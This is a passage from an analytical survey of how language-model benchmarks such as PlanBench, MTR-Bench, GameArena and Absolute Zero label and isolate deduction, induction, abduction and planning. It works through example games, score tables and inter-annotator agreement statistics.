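These systems show that planning can be restated as inference, but a reasoner can make every inference correctly and still plan badly. In the three-block puzzle, someone who begins by stacking B on C has chosen the wrong action without making a logical mistake. The action is possible, and she may know exactly what state it leads to. Checking a plan takes one deduction per step, but finding one requires choosing among sequences of actions, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in about 59 million.

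*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives two reasons why Blocksworld is hard for ordinary language models. They have to track the blocks accurately over many steps, and they have to recover when an action has put something they need out of reach. A benchmark of only short inferences would test neither ability.

Search isn't unique to planning, though. Theorem provers and satisfiability solvers also search, as does anyone trying to think of a hypothesis. This counts against calling planning a fourth kind of inference. Planning problems are still convenient for testing search, because a program can check any proposed plan and a designer can easily make the problems bigger.

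A model may score low on long plans because it makes errors in single steps, even if its search is sound. Suppose a model always chooses the right action but has an independent 2 per cent chance of a slip at each step. It would complete a 40-step plan without error only about 45 per cent of the time (0.98⁴⁰). A designer has to test single steps as well to find out which ability is lacking.

### PlanBench and what came after it

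PlanBench includes tests of both kinds. A program generates a formal planning problem and translates it into English using templates. The model answers in English, and the program translates the answer back and checks it. The benchmark has about 26,250 prompts across eight tasks, set in Blocksworld and in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. Valmeekam and colleagues count only two of these tasks as actual planning and call the rest simpler auxiliary tasks. The table shows their Blocksworld results for GPT-4 on five of the eight tasks, with the reasoning type that best fits each one under the definitions used here.

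| Test | What the model has to do | Closest type | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Find any plan that works | Planning | 34.3% |
| Cost-optimal planning | Find the cheapest plan | Planning | 33.0% |
| Plan verification | Judge a plan and identify any fault | Deduction | 58.6% |
| Plan execution | Work out the state a given plan leads to | Deduction | 31.8% |
| Plan generalisation | Extend a pattern from an example plan | Induction | 28.2% |

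InstructGPT-3, an older model, managed 6.8 per cent on plan generation. It would be easy to conclude from such numbers that these models could not search. But GPT-4 did no better when the plan was given and it only had to work out the result, so the trouble may have been in following the blocks at all. (The execution test is strict, since the model has to give the complete final state.)

PlanBench also has disguised versions of its problems, which replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings. The disguise does not affect a conventional planner, but language models did much worse on these versions. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested newer models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model solved 62.6 per cent of the plain problems, and no ordinary model reached 5 per cent on the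 disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones.

The same model solved only 23.6 per cent of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. It recognised only 27 of 100 problems with impossible goals as unsolvable, and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54 of them. Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

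Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains. They have since updated the paper with models from 2026. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and some need more than 1,000 steps, while PlanBench's stop at five blocks and 16 steps. They compared the models with three leading conventional planners, each given 30 minutes per problem.

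| System | Plain problems solved (of 360) | Disguised problems solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Language models can therefore plan about as well as the best specialised programs, at least when any working plan will do, though they use far more computing power. Memory of familiar puzzles does not seem to explain the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains through the disguise, including Blocksworld, but not the other four. With the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in those it did not.

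A Blocksworld score depends on the number of blocks as much as on the model, so it means little if that number isn't given. GPT-4.1 solved 92 per cent of the Blocksworld puzzles in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), but only 3 of the 45 plain Blocksworld problems that Corrêa and colleagues set. On a disguised version of the puzzles in *Fluid Representations*, its score fell to 18 per cent.

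It is less certain that the new scores measure search. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the towers from the bottom up. This always works and requires almost no search, though the plan may be longer than necessary. A test designer can rule out this strategy by requiring the shortest plan. Gemini 3.0 Pro may meet that requirement too, since *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that the model's plans were close to optimal in both Blocksworld and an equivalent graph problem.

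Another option is to use a domain with dead ends. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The gap is consistent with search still being a weakness for the language model, but the problems were hard for the planner too, which failed on more than half of them.

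PlanBench is now too easy to rank the strongest models, but researchers still use it to measure the effect of training. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains models on planning, then tests them on four PlanBench domains, on logical deduction, and on everyday planning such as scheduling meetings. The tests outside PlanBench could show whether the training carries over to another type of reasoning.

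### Where other classifications put planning

Recent classifications of AI abilities disagree about whether planning is a kind of reasoning. Three such classifications that draw on research into human cognition appear in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) and *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

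| Classification | Where planning is | What it lists under reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Under "on-the-spot reasoning" | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adaptation |
| Burnell and colleagues | Under "executive functions", with self-control and working memory | Deduction, induction, abduction, analogy, mathematics |
| Fang and colleagues | In the top of three layers, as "planning and decision-making" | Deduction, induction, probability, causation, analogy |

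Only Hendrycks and colleagues join MTR-Bench in grouping planning with deduction and induction, and they leave out abduction. They give planning just one point out of 100, compared with two for deduction and four for induction. GPT-5 gets the full point for planning.

Their sample question shows that a planning question may need little planning. A traveller has 14 days to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and a travel day counts for both cities. Direct flights connect London with each of the others, and she has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The whole itinerary can be deduced from these constraints. London must come in the middle because there is no direct flight between the other two cities, and Bucharest must come last because of the meeting.

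Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind group Peirce's three inferences together and put planning in a separate category. Their framework combines both under "problem solving", which covers understanding a problem, breaking it into parts, planning the actions and carrying them out. By that description, Blocksworld tests problem solving as a whole, not just planning.

Fang and colleagues define planning much more broadly, with 14 subskills that include weighing evidence and winning people's support. Only one of these, "action planning and sequencing", matches the planning in Blocksworld. Fang and colleagues put planning in the top layer because they expect it to depend on lower-layer abilities such as memory and reasoning, but they have not tested this in language models.

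A low score points to a weakness in planning if planning is a type of reasoning on a par with the others, but if it depends on other abilities, any of them could be the cause. In that case, Fang and colleagues recommend follow-up tests to find out which. GPT-4's results on PlanBench support the second, more cautious interpretation. With Blocksworld, a designer could ask the model which actions are possible in a given state, what state an action leads to, and whether a finished plan works, before asking it to find a plan. A model that passes the first three tests but fails to find a plan probably has trouble with search.

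## Matching interactive games to reasoning types

PlanBench starts from a definition of planning and generates problems to fit it. Li and colleagues instead began with existing puzzles and then had to decide what kind of reasoning each one tests. Their example games are Find the Impostors for induction, Password Breaker for abduction, Maze Navigation for deduction and Knight Battle for planning. The easy versions of all four are small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows what inferences they need.

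### Find the Impostors

Each turn, the model names three of the six players and learns whether most of them are impostors or crewmates. It knows from the start that there are between two and four impostors.

There are 15 ways to pick two impostors from six players, 20 ways to pick three and 15 ways to pick four, so the model starts with 50 possibilities. Suppose the impostors are players 1, 3 and 6.

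| Players named | Majority | What follows | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Impostors | At least two of these are impostors | 25 |
| 2, 3, 4 | Crewmates | 1 is an impostor, 4 is a crewmate, and one of 2 and 3 is an impostor | 8 |
| 1, 2, 4 | Crewmates | 2 is a crewmate, so 3 is an impostor | 4 |
| 1, 4, 5 | Crewmates | 5 is a crewmate | 2 |
| 1, 4, 6 | Impostors | 6 is an impostor | 1 |

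The second question only replaces player 1 with player 4, and the majority changes from impostors to crewmates. So player 1 must be an impostor and player 4 a crewmate. The model can then include both in every later question, so that the third player determines the majority.

Every entry in the "what follows" column is a deduction, because it must be true given the rules and the answers so far. Li and colleagues call this reasoning induction because the model combines several observations to work out everyone's role.

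Deduction doesn't cover the choice of which question to ask. Li and colleagues read 50 failed games from across the benchmark and describe inefficient exploration as one of the faults. In their example, a model asks about players 1, 2 and 3 and then about 1, 2 and 4, when it should have asked about a separate group such as 4, 5 and 6. With six players, switching groups makes little difference. If most of players 1, 2 and 3 turn out to be impostors, 25 possibilities remain. Asking about 1, 2 and 4 splits them into 17 and 8, and asking about 4, 5 and 6 splits them into 16 and 9. The best second question repeats exactly one player, such as 1, 4 and 5, which gives a split of 13 and 12. A model that works this out is choosing actions to reach a goal, which is closer to planning than to induction, abduction or deduction.

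The other nine games in the Information Probing class are similar. The model has to find, for example, the centre and radius of a circle, the edges of a tree, or the positions of the largest and smallest numbers in a list. In each case it knows the rules and is looking for particular facts, so no game in the "inductive" class requires it to infer a general rule.

### Password Breaker

The model tries to guess a password, which is a whole number in a given range. After every wrong guess, the password changes by a rule that is also given to the model. For example, with base 2 and a range of 1 to 10, the program writes the password and the guess in binary and compares them digit by digit, putting a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match (the XOR operation). It then divides the resulting number by 10, takes the remainder and adds 1, so that the new password is within the range.

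Suppose the model guesses 5, which is 101 in binary, and the password is 3, or 011. The two differ in the first two digits, which gives 110, or 6. The remainder is 6, so the new password is 7. The model doesn't know that the password was 3, but it can do the same sum for every number except 5:

| Password before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password after | 5 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

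The nine candidates lead to only seven new values, because 3 and 4 each come up twice. If every starting password was equally likely, 3 and 4 each have probability 2/9, and the other five values each have probability 1/9. The best second guess is therefore 3 or 4.

This step resembles abduction as Wu and colleagues define it, because the model picks the most probable hypothesis that is consistent with what it has seen. But it has seen very little that needs explaining. Nine of the ten possible passwords would have produced the reply "Incorrect", and the results of nine small deductions from a known rule favour 3 and 4.

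If the model continues in the same way, guessing 5, 4, 8, 2, 4, 7 and 6 in that order, it is certain to win by the seventh guess, because each wrong guess eliminates at least one of the starting passwords. It guesses 4 twice because the password may have become 4 in the meantime. The model could write out the whole sequence before the game begins, since "Incorrect" is the only reply it can get before it wins. It therefore doesn't need to adapt to the replies, which is strange for the example game of a class called Dynamic Adaptation.

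Li and colleagues report that models playing this game often keep reasoning about the old password after it has changed. These models have failed to apply a rule they were given, so the error is in deduction or in keeping track of the password.

Two other games in the class fit the label better. In Hidden Number Finding, the model asks whether the number is in a set it chooses, and the reply may be a lie, but never twice in a row. Suppose the reply is "yes" for the set 1, 2, 3 and then "yes" for the set 4, 5. The number can't be in both, so one reply was a lie, and the model has to work out which. Attendance Check, in which students may raise their hands dishonestly, poses a similar problem. Deciding which evidence to believe is much more like explaining an observation. But neither game fits the definition of its own class, because the answer is supposed to change during the game, and the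 hidden number and the absent student stay the same.

### Maze Navigation

The model receives a map of a grid, including the finish and the dangerous cells, and moves by pressing U, D, L or R. The left and right buttons may be swapped, and so may the up and down buttons, which makes four possible settings. The setting stays fixed during a game. After each press, the model receives its new position. A move off the edge leaves it where it was, and entering a dangerous cell ends the game.

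For example, in a four-by-four grid, the model might start at row 1, column 1, with the finish at row 3, column 3 and a dangerous cell at row 2, column 2.

1. It presses R and stays where it is. R must have tried to move it left, off the grid, so left and right are swapped.
2. It presses D and moves to row 2, so up and down are normal.
3. It presses D again and reaches row 3.
4. It presses L twice, which moves it right twice, to the finish.

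That takes five presses, one more than the shortest route. Two presses were enough to identify the setting, and the second also brought the model closer to the finish. If the cell to the right of the start were dangerous, either L or R might take the model there, so it should test the up and down buttons first and leave L and R until it has reached a safer row.

Working out the controls is induction if we classify reasoning by what the model finds, but it is also deduction if we classify by certainty, because the model knows that there are only four settings and that they stay fixed. Li and colleagues describe two stages, inferring the hidden mechanics and then applying them. Their label, deduction, fits the second stage better. The second stage is also easier on a grid this small, since the model already knows the controls and can see the map.

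Li and colleagues' account of how models fail at this game also points to the first stage. A typical model tests the up and down buttons, finds them swapped, and assumes without testing that left and right are normal. They call this "hasty generalization", the usual name for a mistake in induction.

Several other games in MTR-Bench's "deductive" class also have rules for the model to discover. In Magnetic Field Exploration, each of four numbers on the grid pushes the player in a fixed but unknown direction. In Color Magic, the model has to learn how each numbered operation changes the colours. There is more induction in this class than in the benchmark's "inductive" one.

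### Knight Battle

Two knights take turns moving on a chessboard. The model plays White and moves first. A player wins by capturing the other knight, or by reaching their own target square when the opponent can't attack the knight there. On the easy six-by-six board, White's target is (3, 3) and Black's is (4, 3).

Suppose White starts at (5, 3) and Black at (2, 6), two squares of the same colour. A knight lands on the opposite colour every time it moves, so White, moving first, will always land on the opposite colour from the square where Black is standing. White can therefore never capture Black, although Black can capture White, so White has to go for its target.

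White can reach its target in two moves, through (4, 1) or (4, 5). After either first move, Black can go to (1, 4), (3, 4) or (4, 5). From (1, 4) or (4, 5) it would be attacking White's target, so White can win on its next move only if Black goes to (3, 4). The route through (4, 5) is worse because Black can capture White there, which someone who looked only at the distance to the target would miss. Against an opponent that picks its moves at random, as Li and colleagues' does, either route gives White a one in three chance of winning on its second move, but the route through (4, 5) adds a one in three chance of losing before then.

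Working out which squares Black attacks is deduction, and so is the argument about colours, but both are used to choose between two moves by looking at what could happen next. Of the four examples, this one fits its label best.

Even here, the fit depends on the starting position. Li and colleagues say their generator excludes positions from which either side could win in one move, but their published pseudocode omits this check. It requires only that the knights start on different squares and that neither is on a target. On the six-by-six board, 310 of the 1,122 positions that meet those conditions, or about 28 per cent, let White win in one move. Anyone who rebuilds the game from the pseudocode needs to add the check, or more than a quarter of the easy games will require no looking ahead.

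### How well the labels hold up

Li and colleagues concede that most of their games require a combination of skills, which is reasonable, since a game with several turns nearly always involves both drawing conclusions and deciding what to do next. The labels are still informative as long as the skill each class is named for determines which models succeed.

The way the games were labelled makes it hard to be confident that each one tests the reasoning type assigned to it. GPT-4o and human checkers sorted the puzzles by class of game, not by reasoning type. Li and colleagues assigned one reasoning type to each class, so the human check doesn't cover whether any particular game tests induction. They also don't report how often the checkers disagreed with GPT-4o. Attendance Check, Hidden Number Finding and Cactus Search suggest that the sorting was loose even by the definitions of the classes.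 In Cactus Search, the model hunts for a fixed hidden point on a map it can see, which is Information Probing, but the game is in State Operation.

Elsewhere, the paper distinguishes the reasoning types less clearly. An appendix describes a single "probe-observe-deduce loop" for all 40 games, in which the model takes an exploratory action, looks at the feedback, and deduces the rules or facts it needs to plan. By this account, every game requires deduction and planning. The description fits Knight Battle poorly, since that game has nothing hidden to probe for. Another appendix lists induction, deduction and planning as the abilities MTR-Bench assesses, but not abduction.

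The paper contains one piece of evidence about what models do in each class. Li and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, read the reasoning of three other models and count four patterns: recalling the original problem, checking for errors, planning the next moves and using earlier feedback. The table shows how many times each model planned per turn on average, with planning's share of all four patterns in brackets.

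| Model | Information Probing ("induction") | Dynamic Adaptation ("abduction") | State Operation ("deduction") | Strategic Gaming ("planning") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 2.3 (8%) | 2.7 (10%) | 3.9 (16%) | 4.1 (19%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2 (9%) | 2.3 (9%) | 3.8 (17%) | 3.1 (19%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.7 (17%) | 3.8 (20%) | 3.5 (19%) | 4.0 (22%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that planning is notably more frequent in Strategic Gaming. Planning's share of all the patterns counted is highest there for all three models. DeepSeek-R1's planning count is higher in the "deductive" class, at 3.8 against 3.1, but the model showed less of every pattern in Strategic Gaming, which makes the raw count a slightly unfair test of their conclusion.

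Still, for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 the large gap is between the two classes in which the model mostly asks questions or makes guesses and the two in which it mostly makes moves, State Operation and Strategic Gaming. If these counts indicate what a class tests, the planning label fits State Operation nearly as well as it fits Strategic Gaming. The counts can't support the other three labels, because none of the four patterns corresponds to induction, abduction or deduction.

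### One game with several labels

Other benchmarks have the same difficulty, and twenty questions is the clearest example. One player thinks of something, and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions. In *GameArena*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) use the game to test deduction, treating each answer as a premise that narrows down the possibilities. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) reply in *Watson & Holmes* that the game is better described as abduction, because the answers are incomplete and often uncertain, and the model has to settle for the most plausible object. *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games* calls the reasoning deductive in one place and inductive in another.

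I think Leelawat and Griffin are right about the game as people usually play it. Elimination guarantees the right answer only if every reply is reliable and the guesser has a complete list of candidates. In the *20 Question Games* study, GPT-3.5 answered the questions, and volunteers who checked 600 of its replies found about 3 per cent wrong. If such errors are independent, about 46 per cent of games that run to 20 questions contain at least one wrong reply (1 − 0.97²⁰). A guesser who rules out everything that conflicts with any reply will therefore sometimes rule out the right answer.

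The type of reasoning a game tests can depend on its environment as well as its rules. With a closed list of objects and a program that always answers correctly, twenty questions would test deduction and the choice of questions, much like Find the Impostors.

In GameArena's second game, Taboo, the model tries to guess a word that a human player is trying to make it say. In the third, Bluffing, it questions a player to find out whether a statement is true. Hu, Li and colleagues link Taboo to abduction and Bluffing to induction. But they measure reasoning the same way in all three games, by how early the right answer appears among the model's guesses and how high it ranks at the end. A high score counts as good deduction in one game and good abduction in another only because the games are labelled differently. Leelawat and Griffin similarly object that the categories overlap, and point out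 that Bluffing also involves explaining inconsistencies in what the player says.

### How to label a game

A more reliable method is to start from a solution. The designer plays the game through, writes down every inference and decision, and notes what the player knew at each point and whether the conclusion was certain. For the game of Find the Impostors above, the list contains five choices of question and five deductions. If the game can be won in different ways, each solution needs its own list, since a model may not play the way the designer expected.

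A list of steps shows what a game involves, but not which step is hard. To find out, the designer can supply one of the missing elements and see how much the success rate rises.

| Game | What to tell the model | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the Impostors | Questions and answers that leave only one possibility | Deduce the roles |
| Password Breaker | The possible passwords after each wrong guess, and how likely each one is | Choose the likeliest |
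| Maze Navigation | Which buttons are swapped | Find a route |
| Knight Battle | Where Black could go after each of White's moves | Compare the moves and look further ahead |

If models that fail at Maze Navigation nearly always succeed once they are told the controls, the game mainly tests whether they can discover a rule, regardless of the reasoning type it is labelled with. If telling them the controls makes no difference, they are struggling to find the route or to do something more basic, such as read the map.

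Golde, Haller and colleagues (2025), in *MastermindEval*, tried this with Mastermind, a game in which a player guesses a hidden row of colours. After each guess the player learns how many colours are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. In one version the model makes its own guesses. In the other, a program has already made a series of good guesses, chosen so that only one row fits all the feedback, and the model has to name it. This removes the choice of guesses and leaves only deduction. With rows of four and six possible colours, the results over 100 games were as follows:

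| Model | Makes its own guesses | Works from the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 30% | 3% |

Deduction was easier for o3-mini than choosing guesses. But the 13-point gain may overstate how weak the model was at choosing them, since it solved 92 per cent of a harder set, with rows of five, using its own guesses.

The other two models, GPT-4o and Phi-4, did far worse when the program chose their guesses, because that version allows only one attempt at the answer. A model that makes its own guesses can miss the only remaining possibility and try again. Golde and colleagues found that many models needed extra guesses after their earlier guesses had ruled out every other row. The low scores of GPT-4o and Phi-4 therefore show weak deduction, but the drop between versions doesn't measure how much the choice of guesses matters. A fair comparison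 would allow the same number of attempts in both versions.

The last step is to have two people label the solutions independently and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who labelled at random would agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which they agree and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose two people label 40 games and each uses all four types equally often. They would agree on a quarter of the games by chance. If they agree on 28, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

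MTR-Bench comes with no such agreement figure. The nearest published ones are for short written problems, and they vary widely depending on what people were labelling. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two people tagged the kinds of inference that test items required. Average kappa was only 0.34 for the broad categories and 0.29 for the finer ones. Raw agreement and kappa are worth reporting together because they can differ greatly. Both people used one of the finer tags so rarely that they agreed on 98.99 per cent of items, yet its kappa was close to zero.

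Agreement was higher in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024), with a Fleiss's kappa (the version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.62. People judged whether a text contained enough information to decide on a claim and, if so, how hard the reasoning was. These judgements are simpler than naming a type of inference.

The highest figures come from *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024), in which people read language models' written solutions to logic problems and labelled the strategies. Kappa was 0.79 in one case and between 0.81 and 1 in all the others. The categories were different, so the studies aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast makes sense. A written solution shows the steps, while someone labelling a bare problem has to imagine how it would be solved, and two people may imagine different things.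 *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) similarly found that people who gave the same answer to an item often explained it with different categories of reasoning. This is a good reason to give the two labellers a written solution along with the rules of the game.

When they still disagree, choosing a single label may lose information. Leelawat and Griffin avoid single labels. Their benchmark uses a detective board game in which the model reads about one location at a time and answers questions about the case after each. They had GPT-5 rate how much induction, deduction and abduction each question required, on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". For a question about how a man died, it rated abduction very high (poison by injection would explain all the signs), deduction high (the victim would have tasted the poison in food or drink) and induction medium (what people generally know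 about the poison's effects).

They also had GPT-5 rate the same questions using only the introduction to each case. The table shows the averages, with 0 for "very low" and 4 for "very high".

| Type | Introduction only | Whole case |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Deduction | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Abduction | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The questions were the same both times, but the rating for deduction more than doubled when there was more evidence to reason from. GPT-5 was the only rater, so it is unclear whether people would give similar ratings. The pattern is to be expected, though, and Find the Impostors shows much the same one. A model naming the impostors after the second question would have to choose among eight possibilities, but only one would remain after the fifth. A designer could ask for separate ratings early and late in the solution of such a game instead of one label for the whole.

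## Building tests that isolate one type

Writing out the solution to a task shows which types of reasoning it involves. Comparing a model's skill at different types is harder, because the tasks usually differ in content, length and format as well, and any of these could cause a gap in scores.

*Wiring the 'Why'* collected accuracy figures from three studies and found medians of 80.0 per cent for deduction, 42.5 for abduction and 28.8 for induction. Each accuracy figure comes from one combination of model, method and dataset, so comparing the medians compares datasets as much as reasoning types. The survey cautions that few experiments test the same models on different types under the same conditions.

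Scores on its own tests of abduction vary widely with the material. The best results were 87 to 88 per cent when models chose between explanations of short everyday events, but only 42.9 per cent on long detective stories, which also came with answer options. That gap of about 45 points within abduction is wider than the 37-point gap between the medians for deduction and abduction. Scores also depend on the format. In a test of medical diagnosis, the best model's top three included the right disease 98.7 per cent of the time when it ranked a list of candidates, but only 63.0 per cent when it had to generate the candidates itself.

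Longer inputs can lower a score even when the type of reasoning stays the same. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), models predicted a program's output, a deductive task. The best score fell from 93.0 per cent with shorter inputs to 77.0 per cent with longer ones.

### The same sentences with a different question

In the published prompts of the syllogism study by Abe and colleagues, the premises are word for word the same in both tasks, and only the instructions and correct answers differ. Abe and colleagues wrote 27 sets of three terms, each with a subject (such as balls), a property that can be observed (being white) and one that can't be observed directly (having been in the bag). Eight patterns of premises for each set give the 216 problems of each type.

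| Rule | Second premise | Correct answer in abduction | Correct answer in deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All things in the bag are white | The balls are white | In the bag | Neither |
| All white things were in the bag | The balls are white | Neither | In the bag |
| All things in the bag are white | The balls are not white | Neither | Not in the bag |
| All white things were in the bag | The balls are not white | Not in the bag | Neither |
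| No things in the bag are white | The balls are white | Neither | Not in the bag |
| No white things were in the bag | The balls are white | Neither | Not in the bag |
| No things in the bag are white | The balls are not white | In the bag | Neither |
| No white things were in the bag | The balls are not white | In the bag | Neither |

(The paper's text gives the smiling people who "had a fun time" as an example of a valid deduction. That is a slip, since the problem has the pattern in the first row.)

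Abe and colleagues tested four models, with and without eight worked examples in the prompt. All four did better on deduction both times.

| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 33.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 72.2% | 28.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.5% | 28.7% | 49.5% |
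| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 53.2% | 75.5% | 84.7% |

Both tasks use the same terms, so differences in content can't explain these gaps. Without this matching, content might have explained them, since GPT-4 scored 12 points lower on abduction problems whose rule contradicted common sense than on those whose rule agreed with it.

The correct answers are not matched between the two tasks, however. "In the bag" or its equivalent is correct for 81 of the abduction problems and "not in the bag" for 27, while in deduction the numbers are reversed. When the premises contained "no" or "not", GPT-4 gave a negative answer about 68 per cent of the time in abduction and 71 per cent in deduction, but a negative answer is correct for only 17 per cent of those problems in abduction and for 50 per cent in deduction.

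A program that can't reason would show a gap similar to GPT-4's, which was 31 points without examples. Suppose the program answers "not in the bag" whenever it finds "no" or "not" in the premises, and "in the bag" otherwise. According to the table of patterns, it would get 25 per cent of the abduction problems and 50 per cent of the deduction problems right, a gap of 25 points. A designer can remove this bias by keeping only the four patterns that begin with "all". Each answer is then correct equally often in both tasks, and the program scores 50 per cent on each task.

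Negative words are only part of the explanation. GPT-4 also seems to have preferred whichever option was certain to be true, since it chose the deductively valid option in 103 of the 108 abduction problems whose correct answer was "neither". Abe and colleagues agree that deduction influenced GPT-4's answers, but they don't think it simply mistook one task for the other. Either way, its abduction score is a poor measure of how well it explains things.

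### One program, three questions

The syllogism study leaves out induction. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers all three of Peirce's types. Its system trains a language model on programming tasks that the model invents. Each task has a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. The model is given two of the three and must supply the third. As with the number machine, the program is the rule, the input is the hypothesis and the output is the observation.

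Take this program, which removes every letter "a" from a word and reverses what is left:

```
def f(text):
    kept = text.replace("a", "")
    return kept[::-1]
```

| Type | What the model sees | A correct answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input "banana" | "nnb" | Compare it with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and the output "nnb" | "banana" | Run the program on the answer |
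| Induction | "banana" gives "nnb", "cat" gives "tc" | The program | Run the answer on other inputs |

Only the deduction question has a single answer. For abduction, "bnn" and "abnn" are as correct as "banana", so Zhao and colleagues accept any input that produces the right output. Accepting only the original input would make abduction look harder than it is. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports considerably lower scores when the model's answers must match exactly than when they are checked by running them.

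Other inputs can be hard to recognise as correct without running the program. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that prints 80 when given 80 and 970. Four models answered 54 and 3 instead, which also produces 80 because the program counts 54 steps in its first loop and 26 in its second.

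Induction has the same difficulty with programs. A program that removes every vowel before reversing the word also turns "banana" into "nnb" and "cat" into "tc". Given "stone", however, the original program returns "enots" and the second returns "nts". No finite number of pairs can guarantee a unique program, because, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out, infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of inputs and differ elsewhere. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), which calls induction the hardest of the three tasks, says that showing several pairs ensures a unique program, which is not strictly true.

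Zhao and colleagues show the model half of the pairs and test its program on the rest, which catches a program that merely lists the answers it was shown. They also give the model a short message about the program to narrow down the possibilities. They put no restrictions on the message, so it could be "remove every a and reverse the word". The model would then only have to translate a description into code, which isn't induction. Showing the model extra pairs is a safer way to narrow down the possibilities in a test.

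The choice of checks can greatly change an induction score. *Codoku* (2026) reports that on CodeARC, a benchmark in which models write programs from examples, the same model's success rate ranged from 57.4 to 72.6 per cent depending on how strict the checker was. *Codoku* also points out that an agent that can run code can execute a complete program instead of reasoning about it. Test designers therefore have to withhold code execution in the deduction task, and also in the abduction task, where a model could try inputs until one worked.

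Liu and colleagues tested models on predicting both the outputs and the inputs of the same 500 programs. Averaged over ten models and settings, success was 54.2 per cent for outputs and 46.9 per cent for inputs. This 7-point gap is much smaller than the 37-point gap between the pooled medians for deduction and abduction. The studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the larger gap came from differences in the test material. Program complexity had a far bigger effect than the direction of prediction, with success falling by 36 points for outputs and 37 for inputs between the simpler and the more complex programs.

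The scoring even affects which of the two types models do better on. Liu and colleagues also gave partial credit for each correct part of an answer, such as one of an object's seven properties. On that measure, models scored 69.3 per cent on inputs and 57.0 per cent on outputs, so they did better on abduction. That may only be because inputs have more parts that are easy to guess.

It is also debatable how far predicting inputs is a separate skill from predicting outputs. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) treats the two as opposite processes. But Zhao and colleagues found that their model solved the abduction task by trying inputs until the output matched, and each trial requires a deduction. A model that can't follow a program forwards will therefore fail at both tasks. To test for a separate weakness in abduction, a designer could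 score input prediction only on programs whose outputs the model predicts correctly. The abduction task also barely tests whether a model can judge plausibility, because any input that produces the right output is accepted.

### Crossing types with data structures

Program questions give the model all the information at once, but Fan and colleagues wanted controlled comparisons in interactive games, where the model has to request evidence. They crossed deduction, induction and abduction with four data structures: sets (unordered collections), sequences (ordered lists), trees (hierarchies) and graphs (networks). If all the deduction games used sequences and all the induction games used sets, a gap between reasoning types might really come from the structures. With games in all 12 combinations, an evaluator can compare types within one structure.

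| Type | Set | Sequence | Tree | Graph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 24 | 61 | 68 | 57 | 210 |
| Abduction | 24 | 39 | 37 | 47 | 147 |
| Deduction | 18 | 36 | 27 | 36 | 117 |

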